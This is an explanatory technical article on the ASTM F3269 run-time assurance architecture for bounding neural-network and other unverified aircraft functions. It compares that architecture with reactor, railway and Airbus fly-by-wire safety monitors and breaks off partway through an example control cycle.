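# Safety monitors for complex aircraft functions: the ASTM F3269 run-time assurance architecture and its use with machine learning

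## Why aircraft designers put a monitor around a function they cannot verify

Run-time assurance (RTA) means keeping a system safe by monitoring and limiting it while it operates. Aircraft designers use it instead of, or as well as, verifying every part before flight. They use it for components whose behaviour they cannot fully establish in advance, such as neural networks.

In a simple example, a neural network flies a parcel drone by turning camera images and sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers trained the network on recorded and simulated flights. It flies well, but they cannot show that it will do so in every situation it may meet, so they add a much smaller program. Many times a second, this program checks the drone's height against a ceiling of, say, 120 metres and its position against a geofence, a boundary on the map. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured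 Neural Network Control* (2022) lists three ways to define a geofence: a polygon of latitude and longitude corners, a rectangle, or a point and a distance. When the drone comes too close to either limit, the small program cuts off the network's commands and hands the motors to a conventional controller that stops the climb or turns the drone back.

The names for these parts come from *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), better known as F3269, from the international standards body ASTM. The network is the complex function, the component that nobody has verified to the required level. The small program is the safety monitor, which selects which component's commands reach the motors, and the conventional controller is the recovery function. A complex function need not involve machine learning. ASTM also intends the term to cover ordinary commercial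 products whose source code the aircraft maker cannot obtain, and car components that have a long service record but none of the documentation that aviation requires.

A drone is a cyber-physical system, meaning that its computers sense the physical world and act on it in a continuous loop. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues from the group that revised the standard, counts avionics (the electronics of an aircraft) among such systems. A drone causes harm physically, by flying too low, too fast or over the wrong field. Instruments measure height, speed and position, so a monitor can track the physical result of a computation without access to the computation itself.

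### What designers ordinarily have to show

The usual route to approval is design-time assurance, which is evidence gathered before operation that a component meets its requirements. How much evidence an applicant needs depends on how bad a failure would be. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has worked out this relationship in most detail for transport-category airplanes, which include airliners. The FAA's rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) sets the criteria, and its advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one way to meet them.

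Engineers first list failure conditions, such as "the aircraft loses all pitch control", and sort them into five classes of severity. Each class has a permitted probability and a development assurance level (DAL), from A down to E, which sets how rigorously developers must work on the function or item whose failure would have that effect. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* matches the five levels to the five classes.

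| Severity class | Worst effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; physical distress, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
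| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; discomfort | about 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no requirement | E |

The 10⁻⁹ figure, one failure in a billion flight hours, applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, not to the whole aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that it comes from a goal of less than one accident in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, for all systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each gets a hundredth of that allowance, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, lead to a catastrophe.

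No manufacturer can establish such a rate by counting failures in flight. If failures come at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To bring that chance below 5 per cent when λ is 10⁻⁹ per hour, T has to be about three billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. For a pump or a relay, engineers can calculate the rate from the known failure rates of parts and the number that must fail together. A mistake in a requirement or a program has no such known rate, because it is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise.

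For simple equipment, developers have traditionally caught such mistakes by exhaustive tests and direct inspection. The FAA accepts that these methods fail for systems that perform complex functions, because either nobody can determine all the states the system may enter or there would be too many tests to carry out. It lets applicants rely instead on development assurance, a disciplined process that makes undetected errors less likely. The process is more rigorous where the possible effects are more severe. Three industry documents describe it.

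ARP4754B covers the aircraft and its systems. The applicant assigns assurance levels, writes requirements at each stage from the whole aircraft down to the single item, checks that they are complete and correct, and then checks that the design meets them. DO-178C covers software items. Developers turn the high-level requirements into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, write the code, and record which requirement each piece of code implements. Testers then run tests derived from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercised. DO-254 applies much the same process to electronic hardware, such as a specialised chip.

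Neural networks run into trouble with test coverage, the measure of how thoroughly tests exercise a program's code. When every line of a program has a written purpose, code that no test reaches is a sign that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the program does something nobody asked for. For the most critical software, developers must achieve what DO-178C calls modified condition/decision coverage. *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, by the NASA researcher Goodloe, lists its main parts: the tests must use every entry and exit point of the program, every decision must come out each possible way, and every condition within a decision must take each possible value. Testers must also show that each condition can change the decision on its own. Suppose the drone's conventional controller contains the line "if the height is above 110 metres and the drone is climbing,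 stop the climb". Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the height condition true, and one with only the climbing condition true. The controller gives the command only in the first test, which shows that changing either condition alone changes the decision.

These levels depend on the aircraft as well as the function. Losing control of an airliner is catastrophic and requires level A. For small uncrewed aircraft, the FAA says level D may be appropriate even for systems whose failure could lead to loss of control, because much less is at stake.

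### Why a neural network does not fit

In conventional development, the designer works downwards from a requirement such as "the drone shall not exceed 120 metres". Goodloe uses the term "actionable specification" for a requirement precise enough to support this work. Such a requirement specifies that whenever the starting conditions ψ hold and the system runs, it finishes in a state where the required result φ is true. A tester who has φ knows what counts as a right or wrong result for every test.

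A network's developers instead choose its layout and training settings, and assemble examples. An optimisation procedure then adjusts thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs fit the examples, so no engineer writes down the resulting behaviour. In Goodloe's phrase, "the data is the algorithm", and people often choose machine learning because they cannot specify what they want. In his example of a program that classifies pictures of birds, the nearest thing to a written specification of a hummingbird is many gigabytes of photographs.

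Conventional code is also traceable, meaning that an engineer can explain why a line is there by pointing to the low-level requirement it serves, then to the high-level requirement above that, and so on up to the aircraft. The FAA says a learned component breaks those links. The lowest-level description of what the component should do is the trained network itself, and nobody can trace a single weight to a requirement about altitude. The developer can still show that the computer runs the network correctly, but this doesn't show that it is the right network.

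Test coverage, the share of a program's code that tests exercise, is also a weak check on a neural network. The program that runs a network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, with few branches, so a handful of inputs will exercise nearly all of it. A badly trained network would pass as easily as a good one, because the two differ only in their weights. Researchers have proposed counting active neurons (the network's individual computing units) instead of lines of code, but Goodloe thinks this kind of coverage is easy to reach and means little.

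Two other kinds of evidence help, though neither fills the gap. Developers can test on examples held back from training, which supports a statistical claim about similar inputs but leaves the response to unfamiliar ones undefined. They can also try to prove a property mathematically. The best-known property is local robustness, which holds for a network N at an input x₀ if every input x within a small distance δ of x₀ gets the same answer, so that N(x) = N(x₀). This is a specification that tools can check, but it means only that the answer is stable near x₀, and a stable answer may still be wrong. Goodloe found that the proof methods worked on small examples but had yet to scale, and he thought the shortage of properties worth proving was the bigger obstacle.

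How much of this matters depends on the assurance level. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel built a network that finds runway signs in camera images and considered three uses for the same network, each requiring a different assurance level. Reading signs aloud to a pilot who can see them anyway requires level D. Braking the taxiing aircraft if the pilot ignores a "do not enter" sign requires level C, and guiding an aircraft with no pilot requires level B or A.

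Dmitriev and colleagues used 500 images from a flight simulator and about 50 real ones, and counted the training images as part of the requirements, which let reviewers check them like any other requirement. Average precision in testing was above 99 per cent, against their own, admittedly arbitrary, requirement of 95. They concluded that a developer could meet all the objectives of DO-178C at level D, where a failure would matter little. From level C upwards, where it would matter more, they ran into trouble with low-level requirements and structural coverage (a measure of how much of the code the tests exercise), neither of which is an objective at level D. The system was hypothetical, and they tested it on an ordinary computer and left integration with aircraft hardware to conventional methods, so the level D result is a demonstration on paper more than a certification.

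### The argument for run-time assurance

Run-time assurance offers the designer a way to use such a component without first solving these problems. The reasoning has four premises.

1. Designers can write the dangerous outcomes as limits on quantities that instruments measure. Goodloe's example is a learned autopilot that must stay inside a geofence, which a program can check during flight; by contrast, no program can check in the same way that a classifier was right to report a Persian cat. Several limits can apply together. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), an account of flight tests on an F-16, software enforced a geofence, an altitude floor and a limit on load factor (the force on the aircraft as a multiple of its weight) while a human pilot deliberately flew at the boundaries. As the jet reached the floor, the software let it pull up but held the load to 4 g.

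2. A simple monitor can detect the approach to a limit in time. A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 7.5 metres in the half second that detection and switching might take, before any recovery has begun, so the monitor has to act some way short of the boundary. ASTM requires the designer to quantify all such delays, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

3. A recovery function works from every state in which the monitor may act. It may perform worse than the complex function, and it may abandon the mission. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a cargo-drone project at the German Aerospace Center in which crossing the geofence leads to termination of the flight, so that the aircraft does not go on over a populated area. In another of their examples a machine-learning autopilot has an automatic recovery function, and the pilot stands behind that as a second backup.

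4. Designers have assured the monitor and the recovery function to the required level, and neither fails together with the complex function. Nagarajan and colleagues set the required level by what the complex function does: if that job calls for level A, the components that bound it need level A. Separation is the other half of the premise. If the network and the monitor both relied on one faulty satellite receiver, both could go wrong at the same moment. Ancel (2024) describes flight tests of drones for use over cities in which the safety software ran independently of the unassured autopilot.

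The conclusion is that designers need not assure the complex function to the level its hazard would otherwise demand.

None of the four premises concerns how the complex function works. They are supposed to hold whatever commands it produces, even the worst ones, so the argument can cover a neural network that nobody can explain, as well as later versions of it. ASTM lists as a benefit of the method that a developer can upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, whereas a developer relying on design-time assurance would have to produce the evidence again for each new version. The conclusion concerns only the level of evidence, and ASTM also advises designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for good design of the complex function.

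## Safety monitors in aircraft, railways and nuclear plants

Reactors, trains and airliners had safety monitors decades before ASTM wrote F3269, and their record is the best practical evidence for the argument behind run-time assurance. These older monitors differ mainly in what happens when they detect a problem. A reactor shuts down, a train brakes, and a railway interlocking blocks a command before anything moves. An Airbus flight-control computer disconnects itself and another takes over. In the Simplex design, control passes to a simpler program. Oak Ridge National Laboratory described many of these systems in a survey for the US nuclear regulator on how industries guard against several computers failing for the same reason.

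### Reactor protection: shutting the process down

A nuclear reactor has separate control and protection systems. The control system adjusts power, pressure and temperature from minute to minute. The protection system shuts the reactor down only when a measurement crosses a fixed value called the set point. Engineers place the set point some way short of the value at which the fuel or pipework would suffer damage, because a shutdown takes time.

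Sizewell B, which began commercial service in 1995, is Britain's only pressurised-water reactor, a type cooled by water under high pressure. *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992) describes two protection systems of different design, each of which detects when plant measurements leave their defined limits. The primary protection system runs on computers. According to Wilson's *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station*, it handles measurements of neutron flux (which indicates how fast the fuel is fissioning) and calculates whether any control rod is out of line with the others, among other tasks.

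Suppose a leaking pipe lowers the pressure of the cooling water. Four separate sets of instruments measure the pressure, and each feeds its own channel, which the station calls a guardline. Each channel compares its reading with the set point and votes for a shutdown if the pressure is too low. If at least two of the four channels vote for a shutdown, circuit breakers open and cut the power that holds up the control rods. The rods then drop into the core and absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. A dead power supply or a broken cable at this last stage has the same effect, because the breakers open unless a signal keeps them closed.

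With two-out-of-four voting, one channel that wrongly signals low pressure cannot shut the reactor down alone, and one dead channel cannot prevent a shutdown. But the scheme only works well if the channels fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each channel has a one in a hundred chance of failing when needed. Three must fail to defeat the vote, and the chance of at least three independent failures is about 4 × 0.01³, or four in a million. If one channel failure in a hundred comes from a cause that disables all four, such as a shared programming mistake, that adds 0.01 × 0.01, or a hundred in a million, which is 25 times the original figure. Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system*, report that common-cause failures, not random ones, limited the reliability that the station could claim.

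Adding copies of the same computer does not protect against a mistake they all share, so designers use diversity, which means doing the same job by different means. Chicago Pile 1, the first nuclear reactor, already used this approach. It had automatic control rods, a separate rod that an operator could release to fall under gravity, and a cadmium solution for flooding the pile by hand.

In the Independent, Brian Wichmann, acting chairman of a group of specialists in safety-critical software, asked whether anyone could rely on the Sizewell B nuclear reactor's 100,000 lines of code. The operator's control and instrumentation manager answered that the reactor's safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly. He could say so because the regulator had required a secondary protection system that contained no software.

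The secondary system uses Laddic logic, in which pulses of current pass through magnetic cores. British gas-cooled reactors had used Laddic devices for years, so engineers had a long record of how often the devices failed. A different company built the system, and its sensors and circuit breakers came from different suppliers. It has its own four guardlines and its own vote, exchanges no data with the primary, and can also shut the reactor down by cutting power to the rod control system. According to Oak Ridge's survey, the primary also has some internal diversity. Each expected fault affects more than one physical quantity, and separate subsystems monitor those quantities. If the designers misjudged how pressure would behave in some accident, another measurement may still cross its set point.

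The secondary system is simpler partly because it does less. A minister told Parliament that the primary would protect against all faults and the secondary against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989), which in the safety case were events expected more often than once in a thousand years. Sizewell B relies on the primary for the rarer ones, and a monitor that has to recognise every possible fault can itself become a complex function. The primary was too complex to accept on trust, and the nuclear inspectorate would not let its software operate without an acceptable safety case, according to Hansard's *Sizewell B*. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes part of the work that followed, a mathematical examination of the code without running it. That analysis used a tool called MALPAS, which is being used for a much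 larger job at Hinkley Point C, according to Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software*.

Each reactor at Canada's Darlington plant has two full computer-based shutdown systems, whereas Sizewell B has one full system and a limited one without software. Each Darlington system can deal with every expected fault alone. One drops solid rods into the core, the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid, and either stops the reactor in under two seconds. Separate teams wrote the two programs in different languages for computers from different makers.

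### Train protection: braking before the limit

Automatic train protection stops a train from running too fast or passing the end of the track it has permission to use. Trackside equipment or a radio link sends the on-board computer the distance to the point where the train must stop. The computer measures the train's speed and position and calculates a braking curve, which gives the highest speed the train can have at each distance from that point and still stop in time.

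A train moving at speed v with braking deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. During the delay t before the brakes take hold, it covers another vt. With a distance d left to the stopping point, the train is safe as long as

vt + v²/2a ≤ d.

A train with a dependable deceleration of 0.7 metres per second squared and brakes that take two seconds to engage needs about 1,500 metres to stop from 160 kilometres an hour. When 500 metres remain, the braking curve allows about 90 kilometres an hour. If the train is going faster than that, the computer applies the brakes, usually after warning the driver. Engineers have to base the curve on a deceleration that the train will achieve on wet rails with a worn brake, so in good conditions it stops well short of the stopping point.

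The inequality does not depend on the driver's intentions or competence. On lines with automatic train operation, a computer drives the train and the protection system supervises it in the same way as a human driver. Railways can therefore hold the driving software to a lower standard than the protection software, and they commonly do. In F3269's terms, the driver or driving computer is the complex function, the braking curve is the trigger threshold (the earlier limit at which the monitor acts) and the brakes are the recovery function. This is the older system most similar to run-time assurance of a learned controller.

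The protection computer can itself fail. SACEM, a speed-control system first used on the RER A line in Paris, guards against this with a technique its developers called a vital coded processor. As it runs, the protection program generates numerical signatures along with its results. Separate hardware compares these with signatures calculated in advance, and any mismatch puts the system into its safe state. For later systems such as Météor, a driverless metro line in Paris, two independently written translators turn the same design into code. One version runs as the protection program, and the other supplies the reference signatures.

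This catches errors in how a computer executes its program, such as those caused by a damaged memory cell. It would miss a braking curve based on the wrong formula, because the signatures still match if the computer executes that formula correctly. The French engineers relied on mathematical proof to guard against that kind of mistake. For SACEM, they wrote and tested the code before proving properties of it, while for Météor they started from a formal specification.

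### The safety bag: checking a command before it takes effect

An interlocking is equipment that stops signallers from setting routes on which trains could collide. It controls whether a set of points may move and whether a signal may show green. Alcatel Austria built a computerised one called Elektra for the Austrian Federal Railways, which first used it in 1989.

Elektra contains two programs. The interlocking program works out how to carry out a signaller's request, and the safety bag checks each proposed action before the equipment carries it out. Suppose a signaller requests a route out of platform 2, and a mistake in the interlocking program makes it overlook a wagon on that route and propose a green signal. The safety bag has a rule that no signal may turn green for an occupied stretch of track, so it blocks the proposal. The system then goes to a safe state.

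The safety bag confirms that the main program takes "safe, not necessarily correct, actions", in the words of EN 50128, the European standard for railway software. It does not work out which route would be best or whether the signaller will get the route requested, so it is much easier to write than a second interlocking.

Alcatel's engineers also worked from different sources, deriving the interlocking program from a description of what the equipment should do and the safety bag from the railway authority's operating regulations. If the functional description omitted a danger, the regulations might still cover it. Different teams wrote the two programs in different languages, one as a sequence of procedures and the other as a set of rules. But both programs ran on identical computer platforms, with three copies of each program to catch hardware faults. Thales' product page *LockTrac 6111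 ESTW L90* shows that Elektra later went on sale at safety integrity level 4 (SIL 4), the highest level in railway and industrial standards.

IEC 61508-7, the catalogue of methods that accompanies the main international standard on functional safety, also includes the safety bag technique. EN 50128, which draws heavily on that standard, recommends a safety bag for SIL 4 software but "highly" recommends defensive programming and diverse programming. In defensive programming, a program checks its own data and sequence of steps for anomalies. In diverse programming, several teams each write the whole program and the system compares the results. Railway engineers have thus treated the safety bag as one useful layer among several, added to a main program that they had also developed carefully.

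### Command and monitor pairs: disconnecting a faulty computer

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which calculate how far to move the elevators, ailerons and other control surfaces. In *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris set out two requirements for such a system, safety and availability, which Airbus meets by different means. Safety means that the system must not send wrong signals, and availability means that it must keep working.

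Each flight-control computer consists of two computers side by side, a command channel and a monitoring channel. When the pilot pulls back on the stick, the command channel calculates how far the elevator should move and sends the order. The monitoring channel, with its own processor, memory, power supply and software, makes a comparable calculation. The results rarely match exactly because the two channels sample their inputs at slightly different moments, so on the A340 a difference counts as a failure only if it exceeds a threshold and lasts for some time. Relays then cut the computer's connections to the rest of the aircraft, and the monitoring channel shuts a valve that puts the actuator on standby. The whole computer drops out because it is impossible to tell from two results alone which channel was right.

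Backup computers provide availability. On the A340-600, the first primary computer normally controls pitch. If it disconnects, another primary takes over almost at once, with little or no jerk, and two secondary computers are available if that one also fails. Any one of the four can control the aircraft. Three would satisfy the safety objectives, but Airbus added the fourth so that the aircraft can take off with one already broken.

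The secondary computers use different processors and coding tools from the primary ones. They are also simpler, leaving out functions such as some of the protections that stop a pilot from stalling or overstressing the aircraft. Their control laws give a less comfortable ride, but having fewer functions means less can go wrong. Traverse and colleagues describe a case in service where this diversity helped. After the air conditioning failed on an A320, the temperature rose and both computers of one type shut down, apparently because of a component fitted to one batch. The other type was unaffected by that weakness.

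Boeing, by contrast, decided against diverse software for the 777. It first planned to have separate teams write different programs for the three processing lanes in each flight computer. It dropped the plan because managing several teams would itself lead to errors, and keeping them apart would make it harder for engineers to correct mistakes in the requirements. Boeing also doubted that separately written programs would avoid the same mistakes. It instead used one program, written in Ada, and ran it on three types of processor with three different compilers (the tools that turn source code into machine instructions).

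The same doubt applies to command and monitor pairs. On the A320, different teams wrote the two programs in different languages, but according to Oak Ridge's account they worked from the same functional requirements. If those requirements specify the wrong response to some rare combination of speed and angle, both channels calculate the same wrong answer, and comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

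### Simplex: switching to a simpler controller

Simplex tests the state of the controlled system instead of making the comparison. A high-performance controller normally runs the system, and a simpler one, backed by much stronger evidence, stands by to protect it. Nagarajan and colleagues trace F3269's basic idea to Seto and colleagues, who proposed the Simplex architecture in 1998, and to Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which applied it in an aerospace context in 2001.

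A pole balanced on a moving cart shows how this works. The high-performance controller keeps the pole upright while moving the cart along a demanding path. The simple controller only keeps the pole upright, and it can do so only if the pole has not already tipped too far or too fast. It might recover from tilts of up to 15 degrees when the pole is moving slowly, but only from smaller tilts when the pole is falling quickly. The monitor must switch to the simple controller while the pole is still within those limits. It doesn't need to compute the best command, and the high-performance controller can make any number of mistakes as long as the pole remains recoverable.

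A pair of Airbus channels would detect a wrong command whether or not it was dangerous, but would miss a dangerous command that both had calculated. A Simplex monitor instead ignores harmless errors and catches dangerous ones whatever their cause, provided that someone has correctly identified the states from which recovery is possible.

The Space Shuttle had a similar division between complex and simple software. Four identical computers ran the main flight program. A fifth ran a backup that different contractors had written from a separate, reduced set of requirements, without reusing any of the main program's code. The backup had about 12,000 words of instructions, roughly half of them for flight control, because NASA wanted it small enough to test exhaustively. There was no automatic monitor of the Simplex kind, so the crew had to decide when to switch to the backup. Because the four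 main computers ran the same program, they could all fail together without their outputs first differing. This happened during simulator training, when all four locked up while carrying out an aborted launch because a counter had failed to reset.

Sha also used the Boeing 777 as an example, but Oak Ridge's description only partly supports the comparison. The 777 does have a degraded mode with very limited functions, as well as simple mechanical controls. However, its main defence is a set of three flight computers with three lanes each, which compare results and replace a failed lane with another running the same program. Oak Ridge describes no check that the simpler mode can still recover the aircraft from its current condition, and that check is essential to Simplex. Automatic ground collision avoidance, which takes over from a fighter pilot who is about to hit the ground, is a closer match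 to Simplex.

### Stopping safely and continuing safely

These systems leave their operators in very different positions once the monitor has acted.

| Monitor | What it supervises | What happens on detection | What must still work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection | Plant control system and operators | Control rods drop into the core | Cooling of the fuel |
| Train protection | Driver or driving computer | The train brakes | The brakes |
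| Elektra safety bag | Interlocking program | The system goes to a safe state | Signals that stay at stop |
| Airbus monitoring channel | Command channel | The computer disconnects | Another flight-control computer |
| Simplex monitor | High-performance controller | The simpler controller takes over | The simpler controller, for as long as needed |

Whether a process has a safe resting state is a matter of degree. A railway can stop all its trains and keep them stopped while engineers find the fault. A reactor's chain reaction ends within seconds of shutdown, but the fuel goes on producing heat, so the protection systems at Sizewell B also start emergency cooling. Chemical plants are harder still to stop safely, because in some of them lowering the temperature lets material solidify and block the pipes, and pressure then builds up behind the blockage.

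An airliner at cruising height has no such state, though some of its functions can be shut off safely. Early digital systems on aircraft such as the Airbus A310 controlled only the slats, flaps and spoilers, the movable panels that change a wing's lift and drag. If one of these surfaces moved on its own, the result could be catastrophic, but if the system stopped, the crew just had more work to do, so a monitor that cut the power was enough. On the A320, computers took over all the control surfaces. Cutting the power was no longer an acceptable response to a fault, so Airbus designed the system to remain available in all circumstances.

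This raises the demands on the recovery function. Train brakes only need to remove energy, and in many designs they apply themselves when power or air pressure fails. An aircraft's recovery function has to keep the aircraft flying, which requires working sensors, actuators and electricity, possibly for hours if the nearest suitable runway is far away. If it fails before landing, there may be no further backup. Aircraft have no general equivalent of a reactor's fail-safe wiring, in which a broken cable leads to the safe outcome.

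Timing the switch is also harder in an aircraft. A train's braking curve depends on two changing quantities, speed and distance, and the train can only slow down along a fixed track. For an aircraft, the latest safe moment to switch depends on height, speed, attitude, weight and wind. If the monitor acts too late, no controller can save the aircraft, and if it acts too early, it replaces a function that was working well with one that may fly less well. A needless shutdown loses a power station some days of production, whereas a needless switch in an aircraft may leave the crew dealing with a sudden change of controller during an approach.

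Oak Ridge notes that flight controls act all the time, so a pilot notices quickly when they stop responding, whereas a reactor's protection system acts so rarely that operators may discover a failure only when they need it. But this advantage belongs to the function that normally flies the aircraft. A monitor or recovery function that waits in the background has the same problem as the reactor's protection system. Airbus keeps its standby computers powered so that hidden faults become apparent before the computers are needed.

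Run-time assurance is easier to apply to a small drone over empty fields than to an airliner, because the drone can sometimes land at once or deliberately end its flight, much as a train can stop.

### What carries over to a learned component

Checks on measured physical quantities carry over best to machine learning. A braking curve depends only on the train, so it is as valid when a neural network controls the train as when a human driver does. The safety bag also carries over where there are already written rules for safe actions that don't refer to how the function works. Railway regulations provide an unusually complete set of such rules, but there is no comparable set for classifying images.

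*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examines the effect of putting a learned component into established aircraft design patterns. In the pattern closest to the Airbus pair, a monitor uses the function's inputs to judge whether its output is valid. Existing guidance would let designers develop the monitor at assurance level A and the complex function at level C, which is the relief that run-time assurance is meant to allow. Fenn and colleagues have two reservations about the pattern. First, simple range checks may be too weak, because a learned component can produce an output that looks normal but is unsafe in its context. A monitor that can recognise such outputs may itself be hard to verify, a difficulty that the designers of Sizewell B's primary system had already met with conventional software. Second, the pattern assumes that losing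 the function altogether does little harm, which is true of many reactor and railway functions but seldom true of flying.

Comparing two channels works poorly for learned functions. With conventional flight software, two teams can work from the same requirements and produce results that should nearly match. A learned function often lacks such requirements, so a second team would have nothing to work from. Engineers could train two networks and compare their outputs, but networks trained on similar images may make the same mistakes, and when they disagree, nobody knows in advance how large a difference is harmless. A Simplex-style monitor avoids this problem because it does not need a second output for comparison.

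Fenn and colleagues also consider an arrangement in which the main function detects its own failure and requests the backup. A conventional flight computer can report that it has lost a sensor or missed a deadline, but a neural network that misreads a scene still returns an answer on time and in the usual form. Fenn and colleagues know of little evidence that learned perception systems can detect their own failures, so an external monitor has to do it.

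Years of use in other reactors justified the choice of Laddic logic for Sizewell B, and Traverse and colleagues count more than 40 million flight hours for Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft. The monitor and the recovery function can build up a similar service record if they stay the same while the network changes, but a network that its developers retrain every few months cannot.

The most important limit on the precedent is that it does not cover an unverified function in a vehicle that has to keep moving, as a learned autopilot under F3269 would be. Railways allow drivers and driving computers to remain unproven because train protection backs them up, and a reactor's control system does not have to meet the standard of its protection system. Both a train and a reactor can be stopped. An airliner has to keep flying, and Airbus did not use its monitoring channels to relax the development of the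 command channels. Traverse and colleagues write that regulations do not clearly require a design to tolerate its own design errors unless the manufacturer wants to reduce its assurance work. Airbus nevertheless added monitors and dissimilar computers to a flight-control system it had developed at level A. The long record on the ground therefore supports using a monitor to guard an unverified function, while the airliner record supports adding a monitor to a function that is already well verified.

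Nuclear regulators have stayed cautious even about conventional software. For the UK EPR, the reactor design chosen for Hinkley Point C, the Office for Nuclear Regulation wanted proof that a newly added backup was diverse from the computer-based safety systems. EDF Energy's *I&C Tools, Development Process and Substantiation* calls this backup the Non-Computerised Safety System. In a more recent assessment of another design, the regulator accepted a hardware-based secondary system as adequately diverse. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, reports that countries have not agreed on how much diversity a backup needs. The British government has also funded the University of Bristol's *Reliability Limits of Programmable Protection Systems*, a project on whether a reactor could one day rely on programmable systems alone. All of this concerns software written by people, and if that software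 still needs a backup without software, a neural network in the same role would need at least as much backup.

Traverse (2026), one of the engineers behind Airbus fly-by-wire, suggests three roles for AI in aircraft in *The Past Shapes the Future*, a talk that gives his own, unofficial view. An adviser would help with radio messages and documents. A virtual co-pilot would detect that the crew is incapacitated and land the aircraft. A crew under stress would activate a "savior" to devise a way out of an emergency that nobody had foreseen. He tentatively puts the adviser at assurance level C and the other two at level B. The co-pilot and the savior would reverse the usual arrangement, because the learned component would take over when the normal means of flying had failed. Under F3269, that is the job of the recovery function, which must be assured.

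## The ASTM F3269 architecture, component by component

F3269 divides the Simplex architecture, in which a simple controller backs up a complicated one, into parts that a designer can specify separately. ASTM's committee on uncrewed aircraft published the standard about fifteen years after engineers first worked on run-time assurance under that name.

### From an Air Force study to a standard

Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues (2013), in *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems*, trace run-time assurance to Barron Associates, a research company, and Lockheed Martin, which were developing it for advanced flight controls by about 2002. Their study, for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, asked specialists in control theory and computer science which algorithms can guarantee safe bounds, how to make those algorithms fast enough to run in flight, how to guarantee their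 timing, and how models and simulation can speed up the work. They wanted to move the burden of proof from the adaptive software, which nobody could test exhaustively, to the mechanism that bounds it. They noted that nobody had yet developed a common framework for doing this in autonomous vehicles.

The laboratory also funded a three-year project at Barron Associates under John Schierman. According to the project's slides, *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, the team extended Simplex with several recovery actions and several transition controllers. The transition controllers bring an aircraft from the state in which the advanced controller failed to one that the simple controller can handle. With a single recovery controller, designers had to confine the advanced controller to states from which the recovery controller could recover, which left little reason to have an advanced controller.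 Schierman's 2015 study also considered run-time assurance at four levels, from keeping one aircraft stable to planning a fleet's missions.

The next step was motivated more by cost than by machine learning. In *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems*, Hook, Clark and colleagues (2016) wanted to get cheap autopilots into small private airplanes, where loss of control caused over 40 per cent of fatal accidents. Fitting even a simple, dated autopilot to a Cessna 182 cost $20,000 to $25,000, more than some owners' airplanes were worth. They proposed using an uncertified autopilot with a certified monitor that would disengage it and return control to the pilot.

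ASTM published the first edition as *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017). It was nine pages long and covered only uncrewed aircraft. The 2021 edition has 21 pages. ASTM dropped "flight" and "unmanned" from the title and now says the method may suit parts of crewed aircraft and ground systems too. A marked-up comparison of the editions, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), shows several other changes:

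- In 2017, a complex function was software whose behaviour is hard to predict. In 2021, it is any software or hardware that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance.
- Components with enough evidence behind them were "pedigreed" in 2017 and are "assured" in 2021.
- The 2017 monitor watched the state of the aircraft. The 2021 monitor may also watch what the complex function commands.
- The switch once fed a "vehicle management system", meaning the autopilot and flight controls. It now feeds the "larger system", which may be an engine or a single piece of avionics.

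The 2021 edition also added arrangements with several monitors and more worked examples. In 2026, ASTM still listed it as active and the 2017 edition as historical.

### One control cycle

In the parcel drone example, a neural network flies the drone, the ceiling is 120 metres and the monitor acts at 110 metres. The drone is at 108 metres and the network is commanding a climb.

The input manager handles the measurements first. Some are assured data, perhaps from a certified altimeter. Others, perhaps from a cheap laser rangefinder, are unassured, and the monitor may not use them directly. ASTM requires the input manager to put all unassured data through data conditioning, which means discarding invalid values, forcing values into their permitted range or marking them as out of range. This catches a voltage that is too high, a message in the wrong format or a result that isn't a number.

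Dynamic consistency checking comes next, and it applies to assured data as well. The input manager compares independent measurements using a model of how the aircraft behaves. Suppose the altimeter reads 104 metres and, a tenth of a second later, 108. Each value is plausible on its own, so both pass conditioning. Together they imply a climb of 40 metres a second, which the drone cannot manage, and the accelerometers show no matching acceleration. These are grounds for the input manager to reject the second reading. It may also vote among several sensors or combine data from poor ones into a better estimate, and it must attach figures for accuracy, precision, update rate and delay to everything it sends on.

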